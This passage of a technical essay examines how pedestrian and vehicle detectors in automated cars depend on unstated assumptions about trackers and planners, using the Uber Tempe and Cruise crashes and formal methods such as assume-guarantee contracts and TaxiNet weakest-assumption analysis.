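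Some of the errors in the count would not matter on the road. Borg and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.5, so a box around only part of a pedestrian counted as a false positive. Most of the false positives that remained with the cage were detections of distant children, for whom braking would be correct. Distant children cover so few pixels that a small error in the box pushes the IoU below 0.5. The team found this definition of a false positive so counter-intuitive that they recommend training project staff in it.

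Scenes without pedestrians were also a problem. Nothing appears in a simulator unless somebody puts it there, so the detector had seen almost no objects that it should ignore. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. They consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK detected the person at the first opportunity and braked every time, but two scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian was 15 metres away and the car hit them at 3 metres per second, after slowing from 11. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran toward a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit her. The detector had met its requirements in both cases, and the system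 requirement is only that SMIRK start braking when a collision is imminent.

Borg and colleagues selected the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of appearance, position, direction and speed, intending to cover every pair of values. But 25 scenarios are too few, because six appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of those. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight toward the car, and in that scenario the car hardly slowed.

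## What trackers and planners rely on without saying so

Suppose two cars driving in town are identical except for their pedestrian detectors. Each is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead. The usual delays add up to one second, and the cars then brake hard, at 7 m/s². If a car's detector finds the child at once, the car travels 13.9 metres during that second and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops about 2 metres short of her.

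Testers have measured both detectors on two-second recordings of such scenes, with 20 images a second. One detector flickers, missing every tenth image. The other blacks out, missing 20 images in a row in one recording out of five and none in the other four. Over five recordings, each detector misses 20 of 200 images, so both have a recall of 90%. They also raise the same false alarms and place their boxes equally well, so their precision and position error are identical.

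Both cars use the same simple tracker. It accepts an object once the detector has found it in 6 of the last 8 images, and drops an object after 10 images without a detection. The flickering detector never causes trouble, because the tracker accepts the child within 7 images and the gaps between detections are always well short of 10 images.

The blackout detector causes a collision in one in five encounters. If the blackout starts as the child appears, the car covers 13.9 metres before the first detection and another 13.9 before full braking. It then has 2.2 metres left and hits her at about 46 km/h. If the blackout starts just as the brakes reach full force, the tracker keeps the child on its list for half a second and then drops her. By then the car has slowed to 37 km/h. If the planner then releases the brakes, the car reaches her before it can detect her, accept her and brake again.

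A tracker that kept objects on its list for longer after the detector lost them would prevent the collision in which the car releases its brakes, but it would also keep false detections for longer. It would not help if the detector missed a child from the start.

Shuffling the 200 images would not change recall, precision, average position error or mAP, so no threshold on any of these measures can separate the two detectors.

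### What makes an assumption unstated

The planner in the second car depends on the detector never failing to detect a child for a whole second, but no written requirement specifies this. An unstated assumption is a property of a component's output that the planner or operator depends on but no requirement specifies. Engineers can test for one by asking whether a component could meet every written requirement, yet lack the property and so let the hazard occur.

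An unstated assumption is harder to find than a wrong requirement or a violated one. If a required detection distance of 50 metres is wrong for a car with a slower tracker, anyone who repeats the calculation can find the error. Ordinary testing would reveal a violated requirement, such as a measured recall of 80% where 90% is required.

A recorded assumption, such as AMLAS's A1.1, is more similar, but it is written down. The blackout detector passes every test, and no one reading the documents would find the assumption there to question it.

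### Empty space, strange objects and late answers

Planners generally work from a list of objects and treat the rest of the road as free. But a detector also reports nothing when it has failed or when an object is outside its view. Suppose the town car is waiting at a crossing and a toddler sits down in front of the bumper, below the camera's field of view. A requirement to detect every pedestrian visible in the image does not cover the toddler, so the detector meets the requirement, and the planner treats the space as free and moves the car forward.

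A planner also depends on every relevant kind of object having a class. The US National Academies describe roads as an open world, where a system will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operational design domain. They recommend slowing down and moving closer when the system cannot identify something ahead. This requires a detector that can flag unfamiliar objects, which is hard to guarantee. A network learns the features that separate its training classes, so it may mistake a new kind of object for a known one if they differ only in other features. Rejecting a familiar kind of object is also dangerous, as when SMIRK's safety cage rejected the construction worker.

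Small position errors can still cause a tracker to misjudge speed. Suppose a requirement allows an error of half a metre in each image. If the error drifts from half a metre on one side of a pedestrian to half a metre on the other within a second, every image complies, but the tracker's estimate of her speed is wrong by 1 m/s. If she is 2 metres from the car's path and walking toward it at 1.4 m/s, she would seem to be moving at 0.4 m/s. If the car is 30 metres away, the planner would predict that it will pass before she reaches its path, but she would be a metre inside the path when the car arrived.

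Random errors are a problem too. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of half a metre, a speed fitted to 8 images is uncertain by about 1.5 m/s, which is faster than walking pace.

A car can detect a vehicle and still hit it if it misjudges the vehicle's motion. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when one of the company's driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car initially perceived both sections of the bus, but then the rear section hid the front one and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Measuring detection recall would not have revealed this error, because the car had detected the bus. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles. Its later *Part 573 Safety Recall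 Report* on unexpected braking lists reduced sensor precision for vehicles following very closely as one of the causes.

Finally, the detector's output has to arrive in time. Suppose a detector takes 50 milliseconds on average but 300 when a crowd fills the image. It could meet an average limit of 100 milliseconds, yet at a busy crossing the car would travel 4 metres before each result arrived. If the tracker treated those results as current, it would place everyone 4 metres too far away.

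### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in its final accident report how the software's interpretation of her changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
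| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its past positions. The label usually supplied a goal. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled this woman as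 one.

The prediction software relied on labels staying the same, but they changed. It also relied on the labels and goals covering everyone on the road. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Had the software kept the discarded positions, the car could have stopped before hitting the woman. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her for three seconds, and a straight line through her positions would probably have shown that she was crossing. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of collision, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

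Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled nearly 19 metres. Uber told investigators it had added this pause because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The company relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies.

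Recall would not have exposed the problem, since the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, but one such error hardly changes the average accuracy over a large test set. Accuracy is also the same whether a wrong label stays constant or keeps changing. Counting label changes for each tracked object would have revealed more, but it still would not have been enough, because the software predicted that she would move along the next lane whenever the "vehicle" or "bicycle" label held briefly.

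After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation cannot show how much the retained positions helped, because the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian.

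### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's published findings with a law firm's report into a single timeline.

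The robotaxi began tracking the woman 38.3 seconds before it hit her. Its software predicted paths for her and the other car that could have led them to collide, but did not account for that possibility. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second after that first impact, the robotaxi's software dropped her track and then recognised her only intermittently.

The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 6.5 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car commanded braking about half a second later, 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact, whereas Cruise wrote in its public statement that the car "unavoidably struck her".

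The software commanded braking because it had detected "occupied space" ahead and presumed that it might be a vulnerable road user, which Koopman counts among the things that went right. The command did not depend on a pedestrian track. Checking for any obstacle, whatever its label, makes the planner rely less on classes and tracks.

The software that handled the aftermath had no such protection. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car chose between staying put and pulling over based on where the impact occurred, which road users were involved and how severe it seemed. The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the woman about 6 metres and stopped only because the software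 detected an anomaly in the car's motion. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

Two assumptions failed. The collision software relied on accurate tracking just before impact, but the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of someone that close. The decision to pull over relied on the assumption that if the software tracked nobody under the car, nobody was there.

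Average recall would have made the tracking look good. Even if the software had missed the woman in every image after it dropped her track, it would have tracked her for 36.3 of the 38.3 seconds, or 95% of the time. That exceeds the 93% required of SMIRK, even though the two seconds it missed were the ones that mattered. Ordinary driving would also have been unlikely to reveal the fault in the collision software, because Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

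Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functions that work as designed but are inadequate. Neither accident investigation reproduces the company's full component requirements, so Uber or Cruise may have recorded some of these assumptions internally. Calling them unstated is an inference from how the systems behaved.

In a more recent collision, in Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an evaluation on 28 January 2026. The NTSB is also investigating, but its account gives no cause, so the collision does not yet support any conclusions.

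### What ML developers and engineers fail to tell each other

Accidents show that these mismatches can be serious, but not how often they occur. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) provides some evidence from ordinary development work. The researchers, at the Software Engineering Institute, interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020. They counted a mismatch when someone had made an incorrect assumption about part of the system and sharing information would have prevented the problem. Two researchers judged each example independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

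The researchers identified 140 mismatches from the interviews and traced them to 232 pieces of information that people had not communicated. Of these pieces, 36% concerned the trained model, 16% the computing environment, and 15% the model's task and purpose.

Of the missing information about the trained model, 14% concerned decisions, assumptions and limitations, 14% concerned how to interpret the model's output, and 11% concerned evaluation metrics and results. A planner's developers need the first two kinds of information, which together were missing more than twice as often as metrics and results. Test cases and specifications accounted for 17% each, slightly more than any of these categories.

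Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 people, about half of them from the original interviews, on which information mattered most. Data scientists put evaluation metrics first, while software engineers put test cases, assumptions and output interpretation joint first. This difference is small and probably doesn't explain the gap, since all 16 data scientists rated metrics as important or very important and 15 of them gave assumptions the same rating. They seem to know that assumptions matter but still fail to pass them on.

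The study covered ML systems in general, not just safety-critical ones. Most participants were data scientists, and all the interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers. The percentages therefore do not estimate how common unstated assumptions are in cars. Interviews also cannot reveal an assumption that neither team has noticed, like the one about blackouts.

### Would a proper allocation have included all this?

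Defenders of the frameworks can reply that these are failures to follow the method, because a proper allocation would have started from how the whole system could cause harm and included every property the planner needs. AMLAS partly supports them. Hawkins and colleagues require the system safety assessment to identify concrete failure conditions in the ML component's output, and recommend that the system description cover how the component relates to other parts. An engineer who did both thoroughly could well discover that the tracker drops an object after half a second.

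Readers can check how often this happens in published worked examples. The AMLAS crossing, the BSI stop sign, SMIRK, the taxiway signs, the lane-keeping function and Qualcomm's motorway module cover only some of the properties discussed above.

| What the planner relies on | Requirements in the examples |
|---|---|
| Errors do not persist | Borg and colleagues limit repeated misses, Shahbeigi and colleagues limit runs of bad frames, and Pai limits lost signs |
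| An object keeps its history when its label changes | None |
| No detection means free space | Limits on missed objects, but none for places the sensors cannot see |
| Every relevant kind of object has a class | None, though SMIRK's safety cage checks for unfamiliar objects |
| Position errors are unbiased and velocity is usable | Limits on the size of position errors, but none on drift or velocity |
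| Output arrives in time | Borg and colleagues and Abbaspour and colleagues set time limits |

The comparison is a little unfair. Most of these examples involve one kind of object, so label changes hardly matter, and stop signs do not move. The examples are also illustrations, which a real project would expand. Even so, three of the six address runs of errors, and the lane-keeping study derived its limits from what the rest of the system could tolerate. The table therefore supports the defenders on one point, that engineers can write such requirements when they think of them.

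The frameworks offer little help in identifying such requirements. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that neither AMLAS nor the SACE guidance explains in detail how to define and structure ML safety requirements, or how to judge whether they are good enough. Hawkins is the first author of both documents, so this criticism is unlikely to be hostile. They also call the Tempe crash one of the most notable failures connected with safety requirements.

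The defenders' reply also cannot be tested if every omission counts as proof that the allocation was not done properly. A fairer test is whether competent teams that follow the guidance tend to find the missing properties, but there is little evidence either way. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) reports interviews with 11 practitioners about the V-model, a process that pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. It found that the V-model takes extra effort but suits the collaboration problems practitioners face. This modestly supports using a disciplined process, though the interviews did not measure whether teams using it miss fewer assumptions.

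The planning side can also create a new reliance after engineers have allocated the requirements. Uber's prediction software relied on stable labels from the detector because it discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed. An engineer writing requirements for the detector would have needed to know this about another team's code. Uber later changed the prediction software to depend less on the labels. It could instead have required steadier labels from the detector, but engineers can't choose between those remedies without looking at both designs together.

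## Deriving the requirement from the planner

An engineer who knows exactly how the tracker and planner work can determine which detector errors would make the car hit something, then write a requirement that excludes them. Usually, engineers start by listing the properties a good detector should have. Researchers have developed several ways to derive the requirement from collisions instead.

### A stopped car and 14 missed images

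Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, complain that safety cases go from crash rates to detector accuracy without connecting the two. In one published template, the claim about the car is that it has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the claim about the detector is that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

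Salay and colleagues fill the gap with their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It starts from a limit on the probability that perception errors cause a crash, which engineers divide among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses an oncoming car for long enough that the planner starts the turn. For each pattern, engineers multiply the frequency of the scenario by the probability of the errors and by the probability that those errors cause a crash. The sum of the results, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards, must stay within the limit.

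Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply the template to a stopped car in the road ahead in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their tracker loses a car after the detector misses it in 9 consecutive images, and they calculate that 5 more misses lead to a crash. The detector therefore must not miss a stopped car 14 times in a row, which takes 1.4 seconds at 10 images a second.

Salvi and colleagues then estimate the risk. The detector misses a relevant car in about 23% of images, and they assume that their car, driving at 40 km/h, meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.1 hazardous errors per 10,000 images, which would mean 18 crashes an hour at 10 images a second. The figure is so high because they conservatively count every missed image as a crash, dropping the condition that a crash requires about 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent,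 the probability of 14 in a row would be about 1 in a billion. With 80 stopped cars an hour, the car would then crash about once in 10 million hours.

Both estimates use the same detector and the same miss rate. The template has a place for the missing step, a "linking expression" that converts error rates per image into the probability of a sequence. Salay and colleagues point out that this expression depends on the cause of the errors. They treat position errors caused by rain as independent, whereas errors caused by a reflective car body persist from image to image. (Even rain can cause persistent errors if a drop stays on the lens.) Engineers using the template must take a position on whether errors are independent, which is an improvement, but they still need measurements to justify that position.

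The method also relies on a complete list of hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the allowance for unlisted hazards on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this applies data about human drivers to automated ones. Such a list would obviously include rear-end collisions, but engineers could not learn from it that misjudging the hidden half of an articulated bus could cause one.

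### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions. For the town car, the contract for the tracker and planner might guarantee that the car stops for a pedestrian, assuming the detector never misses a visible pedestrian in 10 consecutive images. The detector's contract would then have to guarantee that this assumption holds.

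Contracts also help engineers find the faulty component after a failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) calls a contract failed if its assumptions held but its guarantees did not, and idle if its assumptions did not hold. If the blackout detector from the previous section caused a collision, the planner's contract would be idle and the detector's would have failed.

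If nobody had written the clause about consecutive misses, engineers could still discover the omission before a crash by combining the contracts. Graebener and colleagues use Pacti, a software tool that calculates what a whole system guarantees from the contracts of its parts. Without a limit on consecutive misses, engineers could not correctly derive the guarantee that the car stops. But this method reveals the gap only if the planner's contract is accurate. If the engineers who wrote that contract left out the assumption and still promised that the car would stop, the calculation would yield the guarantee anyway.

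### The weakest assumption on a toy taxiway

Engineers can also calculate the assumption instead of trying to think of it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do this for an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway. They divide the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, the camera and the neural network. P is the safety property, such as staying on the taxiway, and A is an assumption about the network's output. The assume-guarantee rule is:

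If M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Assuming perfect perception would usually be enough to guarantee P, but no network could satisfy that assumption. The weakest assumption is the least demanding A that still guarantees P. It excludes only outputs that could lead to a violation of P, so a network satisfies it exactly when the whole system is safe.

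A toy version shows how the calculation works. Suppose an aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right of a taxiway, and starts in the centre. The network reports one of these positions. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the network reports "left", one position to the left if it reports "right", and straight ahead if it reports "centre".

| True position | Network reports "left" | Network reports "centre" | Network reports "right" |
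|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to the centre | Stays on the left | Leaves the taxiway |
| Centre | Moves to the right | Stays in the centre | Moves to the left |
| Right | Leaves the taxiway | Stays on the right | Moves to the centre |

The algorithm first checks that the aircraft is safe with perfect reports, since otherwise the fault lies in the controller. It then lets the network report anything and marks every combination of position and report that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Working backwards, it also marks every report that leads to a position from which the aircraft would leave the taxiway whatever the network reported. The toy example has no such position, because a report of "centre" always keeps the aircraft where it is. The weakest assumption is therefore that the network never reports "right" when the aircraft is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right.

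Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network meets this requirement. A network that reports "centre" for every image meets it, despite being only 33% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of all three positions, but a network that is 99% accurate violates it if its errors confuse left with right.

### Boeing's taxiing system

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed an aircraft that uses TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

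The coarsest model divides position into three ranges and heading into three, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine are acceptable. One of them is "centre, pointing right", which is wrong but harmless because it still makes the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such rules from the weakest assumption so that developers can test the network on single images. An industrial partner was using the rules to help write requirements for the network.

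The calculation is fast for the taxiway example. The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption for a monitor that uses only the network's outputs has 7. With 101 position ranges, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop. However, this example has only one aircraft to locate. If a street has ten pedestrians who can each be in any of 100 places, there are 100¹⁰ possible arrangements, not counting the directions they are walking.

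Dividing the world into ranges also leaves out motion within a range. The middle heading range extends to nearly 12 degrees on each side, and in the model an aircraft there holds its position if the controller steers straight ahead. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 11 degrees to one side would drift sideways by nearly a metre every second. It could reach the 8-metre limit from the centreline in less than 9 seconds. The proof applies to the modelled aircraft, so somebody still has to show that the model is close enough to the real aircraft.

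Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a large network and its camera satisfy the assumption in all conditions. Testing can find violations but cannot rule them out. They therefore propose checking the network's outputs during operation and stopping the aircraft when a sequence of outputs violates the assumption.

### Why a monitor without the true position must be stricter

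The rule for the toy taxiway refers to the aircraft's true position, but the aircraft needs the network to estimate that position. During operation, a monitor usually has access only to the network's estimates.

In the toy example, the monitor can work out the aircraft's position from past reports alone, because the aircraft starts in the centre and always responds exactly to its controls. Now suppose the wheels sometimes slip, so that a steering command has no effect. If the aircraft is in the centre and the network wrongly reports "left", the aircraft steers right and may end up on the right or stay in the centre. If the next report is "right", the aircraft steers left and could end up in any of the three positions.

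From then on, the monitor can only allow reports of "centre", because a report of "right" would take the aircraft off the taxiway if it were on the left, and a report of "left" would do the same if it were on the right. If the aircraft is really on the right and the network correctly reports "right", a monitor with access to the true position would allow the report, but a monitor with only the reports would have to stop the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that removing information from the monitor can never make the assumption more permissive. In some systems, a monitor with only the reports cannot safely allow any sequence of them.

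A monitor that stops the aircraft too often is not much use. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the taxi run gets longer, although it rises more slowly for a more accurate network. Their published error rates imply a probability of about 8% that the monitor has to intervene by the second image, even if the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead.

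### Replacing the network with a table of errors

A network fails to meet the weakest assumption whether it violates it once in a million flights or every minute, so contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when a component does not meet them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as a reason to calculate probabilities instead.

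Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) had already shown how to do this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it reported each heading. A table of these counts then replaces both the camera and the network in the model, an approach called probabilistic abstraction.

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
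|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for position. At each step, the model draws a report from the tables, the controller responds to it and the aircraft moves. Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. Developers can change the numbers in the tables until the risk is acceptable, and use the result as a requirement on the network. Unlike a single accuracy figure, this requirement would distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

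The result depends heavily on how finely the model divides the taxiway. This analysis used five position ranges, while the coarsest model in the other paper used three. For the same network and images, the error rates give a probability of about 1% that the aircraft violates a safety limit by the second image, compared with the 8% calculated above for three ranges. In the coarser model, an aircraft on the right and pointing right leaves the taxiway at the next step unless it turns, while in the finer model it has another range to cross first. Before comparing such a probability with a tolerable hazard rate, an engineer would have to keep refining the model until the probability stops changing.

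Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check on the network's internal activity that flags images the network is likely to misread. About 82% of images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and gives up after a set number of consecutive failures. They find that the probability of giving up is very small, but their model treats each new image as an independent draw. With a limit of ten, the probability of giving up at any one step would be 0.18¹⁰, or about 4 in 100 million, but glare on a wet taxiway that causes the first failure will probably cause the next nine too.

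The error tables rely on the same assumption, that for a given true position and heading of the aircraft, an error in one image does not make an error in the next more likely. Watson and colleagues partly address this by making separate tables for bright conditions, where TaxiNet estimates heading correctly in 91% of images, and dark conditions, where it does so in 54%. They calculate the risk over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

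| Conditions | Highest probability of a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure describes a taxi run in which day and night alternate at random from one image to the next. It hides the network's fairly good performance in daylight and its terrible performance in the dark. With requirements based on separate tables, the developers would at least know where the network has to improve.

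Watson and colleagues can also bound the total risk when the order of conditions is unknown. If every stretch of taxiing has a risk of at most ε, and the aircraft's likely position at the end of each stretch still meets the conditions assumed at its start, then the total risk over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a risk of 1% per stretch, the bound for 20 stretches is about 18%. But, as with the faded No Entry signs, a marking that the network misreads every time would need its own table.

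### Contracts learned from data

The weakest assumption depends only on the controller and the vehicle, so the network may be unable to meet it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also takes the network's actual errors into account. A perception contract gives a set of permitted perception outputs for each true state of the vehicle. It must satisfy both conformance, which means that the real outputs fall within these sets, and correctness, which means that the vehicle stays safe whichever outputs in the sets it receives.

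Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Li and colleagues fit the sets to data. For a system that lands an aircraft using a camera, they compare the true and estimated positions in many images, then fit a typical estimate and a margin around it for each true position. If the sets are too large to prove that the landing is safe, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and tries again. It ends with either a range of environments in which the proof succeeds or an example of an unsafe landing. It identified a sun low on the horizon as one possible problem. Engineers can use these results to decide which conditions to exclude from the operational design domain if they cannot improve the network.

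The proof holds only if the outputs conform, and with real data some will not. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples. To be 99.9% confident that conformance is no more than one percentage point below the measured value, they would need about 34,500 samples. But the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A separate test set would solve this problem. Even with 99% conformance, a landing with 200 images would include two nonconforming ones on average, which the proof does not cover.

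A vehicle can also use such a contract in reverse, to calculate which true states could have produced a given estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a quadcopter that landed safely this way despite significant perception errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds the rule that the vehicle should act on the riskiest of these states. Suppose the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead and, in past data, cars between 22 and 34 metres away have produced this report in similar weather. The controller then acts as if the car were 22 metres away.

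Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 test scenarios safely. With the learned perception system, it failed in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish them. They attribute the other 12 failures to nonconformance, since the calculated set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data.

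All these contracts limit the error in a number, such as a distance or an angle, but a missed pedestrian is a different kind of error. If the detector reports an empty road, the true states that could have produced that report include a road with a pedestrian on it. A controller that always acted on the riskiest of these states would never drive. For missed objects, the contract would also have to limit where a miss can happen and how long it can last, as in the stopped-car example.

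### Probing the planner with imaginary objects

Engineers may not need a complete model of the planner if they can run it. Planner-centred metrics score a detector by how much its errors change the car's decisions. Testers can give the planner the true objects in a recorded scene, then the detected ones, and compare the two plans. If they also ran the whole sequence through the tracker, the metric could distinguish the blackout detector from the one with scattered misses.

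But these metrics inherit the planner's mistakes. If a planner ignores people at the kerb, a detector's score does not drop when it misses them. The metrics also score only the errors that occurred in the recordings, so a developer cannot use them to learn which other errors would be dangerous.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identify dangerous misses before they happen. Their method, Decision-Guided Speculative Perception, inserts an imaginary object at each point on a grid in front of the car and records whether the planner's action changes. The points where it changes form a "decision-sensitivity field", which can include points where the detector has found nothing.

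The planner in their main tests can keep going, slow down or brake hard. It slows down if stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s². It considers objects up to 80 metres ahead and within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path. Suppose the town car is driving at 50 km/h on a clear road. Ignoring delays, a stationary person anywhere in this corridor would make it slow down, so the field is 80 metres long. If the car is already slowing down gently for something else, only a person within about 28 metres would make it brake hard. If it is already braking hard, the field is empty because no stronger action is available.

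This looks a lot like a requirement on the detector, but Pham Cong and colleagues built the method to save computation. A detector first searches a low-resolution copy of the image. It then examines the sensitive places at high resolution, along with the detections that justify the current action, and repeats this until the action stops changing. On three sets of driving recordings, the method chose the same action as a full high-resolution search in 97.5% to 98.7% of images, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. When the low-resolution search missed objects that required braking, the method found 41% to 75% of them.

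The method can agree with a high-resolution search and still leave the car unsafe. Across the three sets, the method failed to brake at all in 22% to 51% of the episodes that required braking, and the full search failed in 18% to 48%. Both used the same small, general-purpose detector.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that their method always chooses the same action as the full search, but only for certain planners and under ideal conditions. One condition is that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, which is only approximately true. The proof is limited to certain planners because the method inserts one object at a time. Suppose a planner adds up the risk from all objects and brakes when the total reaches 1. Inserting two undetected cyclists with a risk of 0.6 each would make it brake, but inserting only one would not, so the field would be empty. The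 proof covers planners in which the most demanding object alone determines the braking, and planners that choose among fixed paths by the worst object on each. The method can also probe other planners, including learned ones that accept a list of objects, but without the guarantee.

To turn the field into a requirement, engineers could run the probe over many recorded scenes and speeds, and require the detector to find objects wherever the action changed. This would give detection distances based on the actual planner. Engineers would have to account for time separately, because the probe processes one image at a time and cannot distinguish a single miss from a blackout. Like the metrics, the probe also leaves out people outside the corridor, such as a child standing at the kerb 2 metres from the middle of the car's path. The town car's original requirement covered people about to enter the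 crossing, so engineers have to compare the field with that requirement before they rely on it.

### When the planner changes

A requirement derived from a planner applies only to that planner. Suppose engineers change the controller on the toy taxiway so that it moves the aircraft two positions instead of one. Reporting "left" when the aircraft is in the centre used to be harmless, but now it takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The same network can therefore meet the old requirement and violate the new one.

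Miao and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested three steering controllers with the same perception system, correction and weather. Of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, 9 involved one controller and 3 involved another. With the third, the correction worked in all 15 scenarios with rain or fog. Different controllers take the car through different positions, so they also expose different perception errors. The perception system would therefore be good enough for only one of these controllers.

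Recalculating a requirement may take only seconds if engineers have a formal model. For the stopped-car pattern, they would have to repeat the analysis of the tracker and the braking distance. Meeting the new requirement could take much longer, because developers may have to collect data, retrain the network and test it again. If a team updates its planner every few weeks, its perception tests could therefore always apply to an older version. The team could avoid some of this work by giving the detector a stricter requirement than the current planner needs. This leaves room for later changes but gives up part of the advantage of the weakest assumption.

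## What human operators are assumed to do

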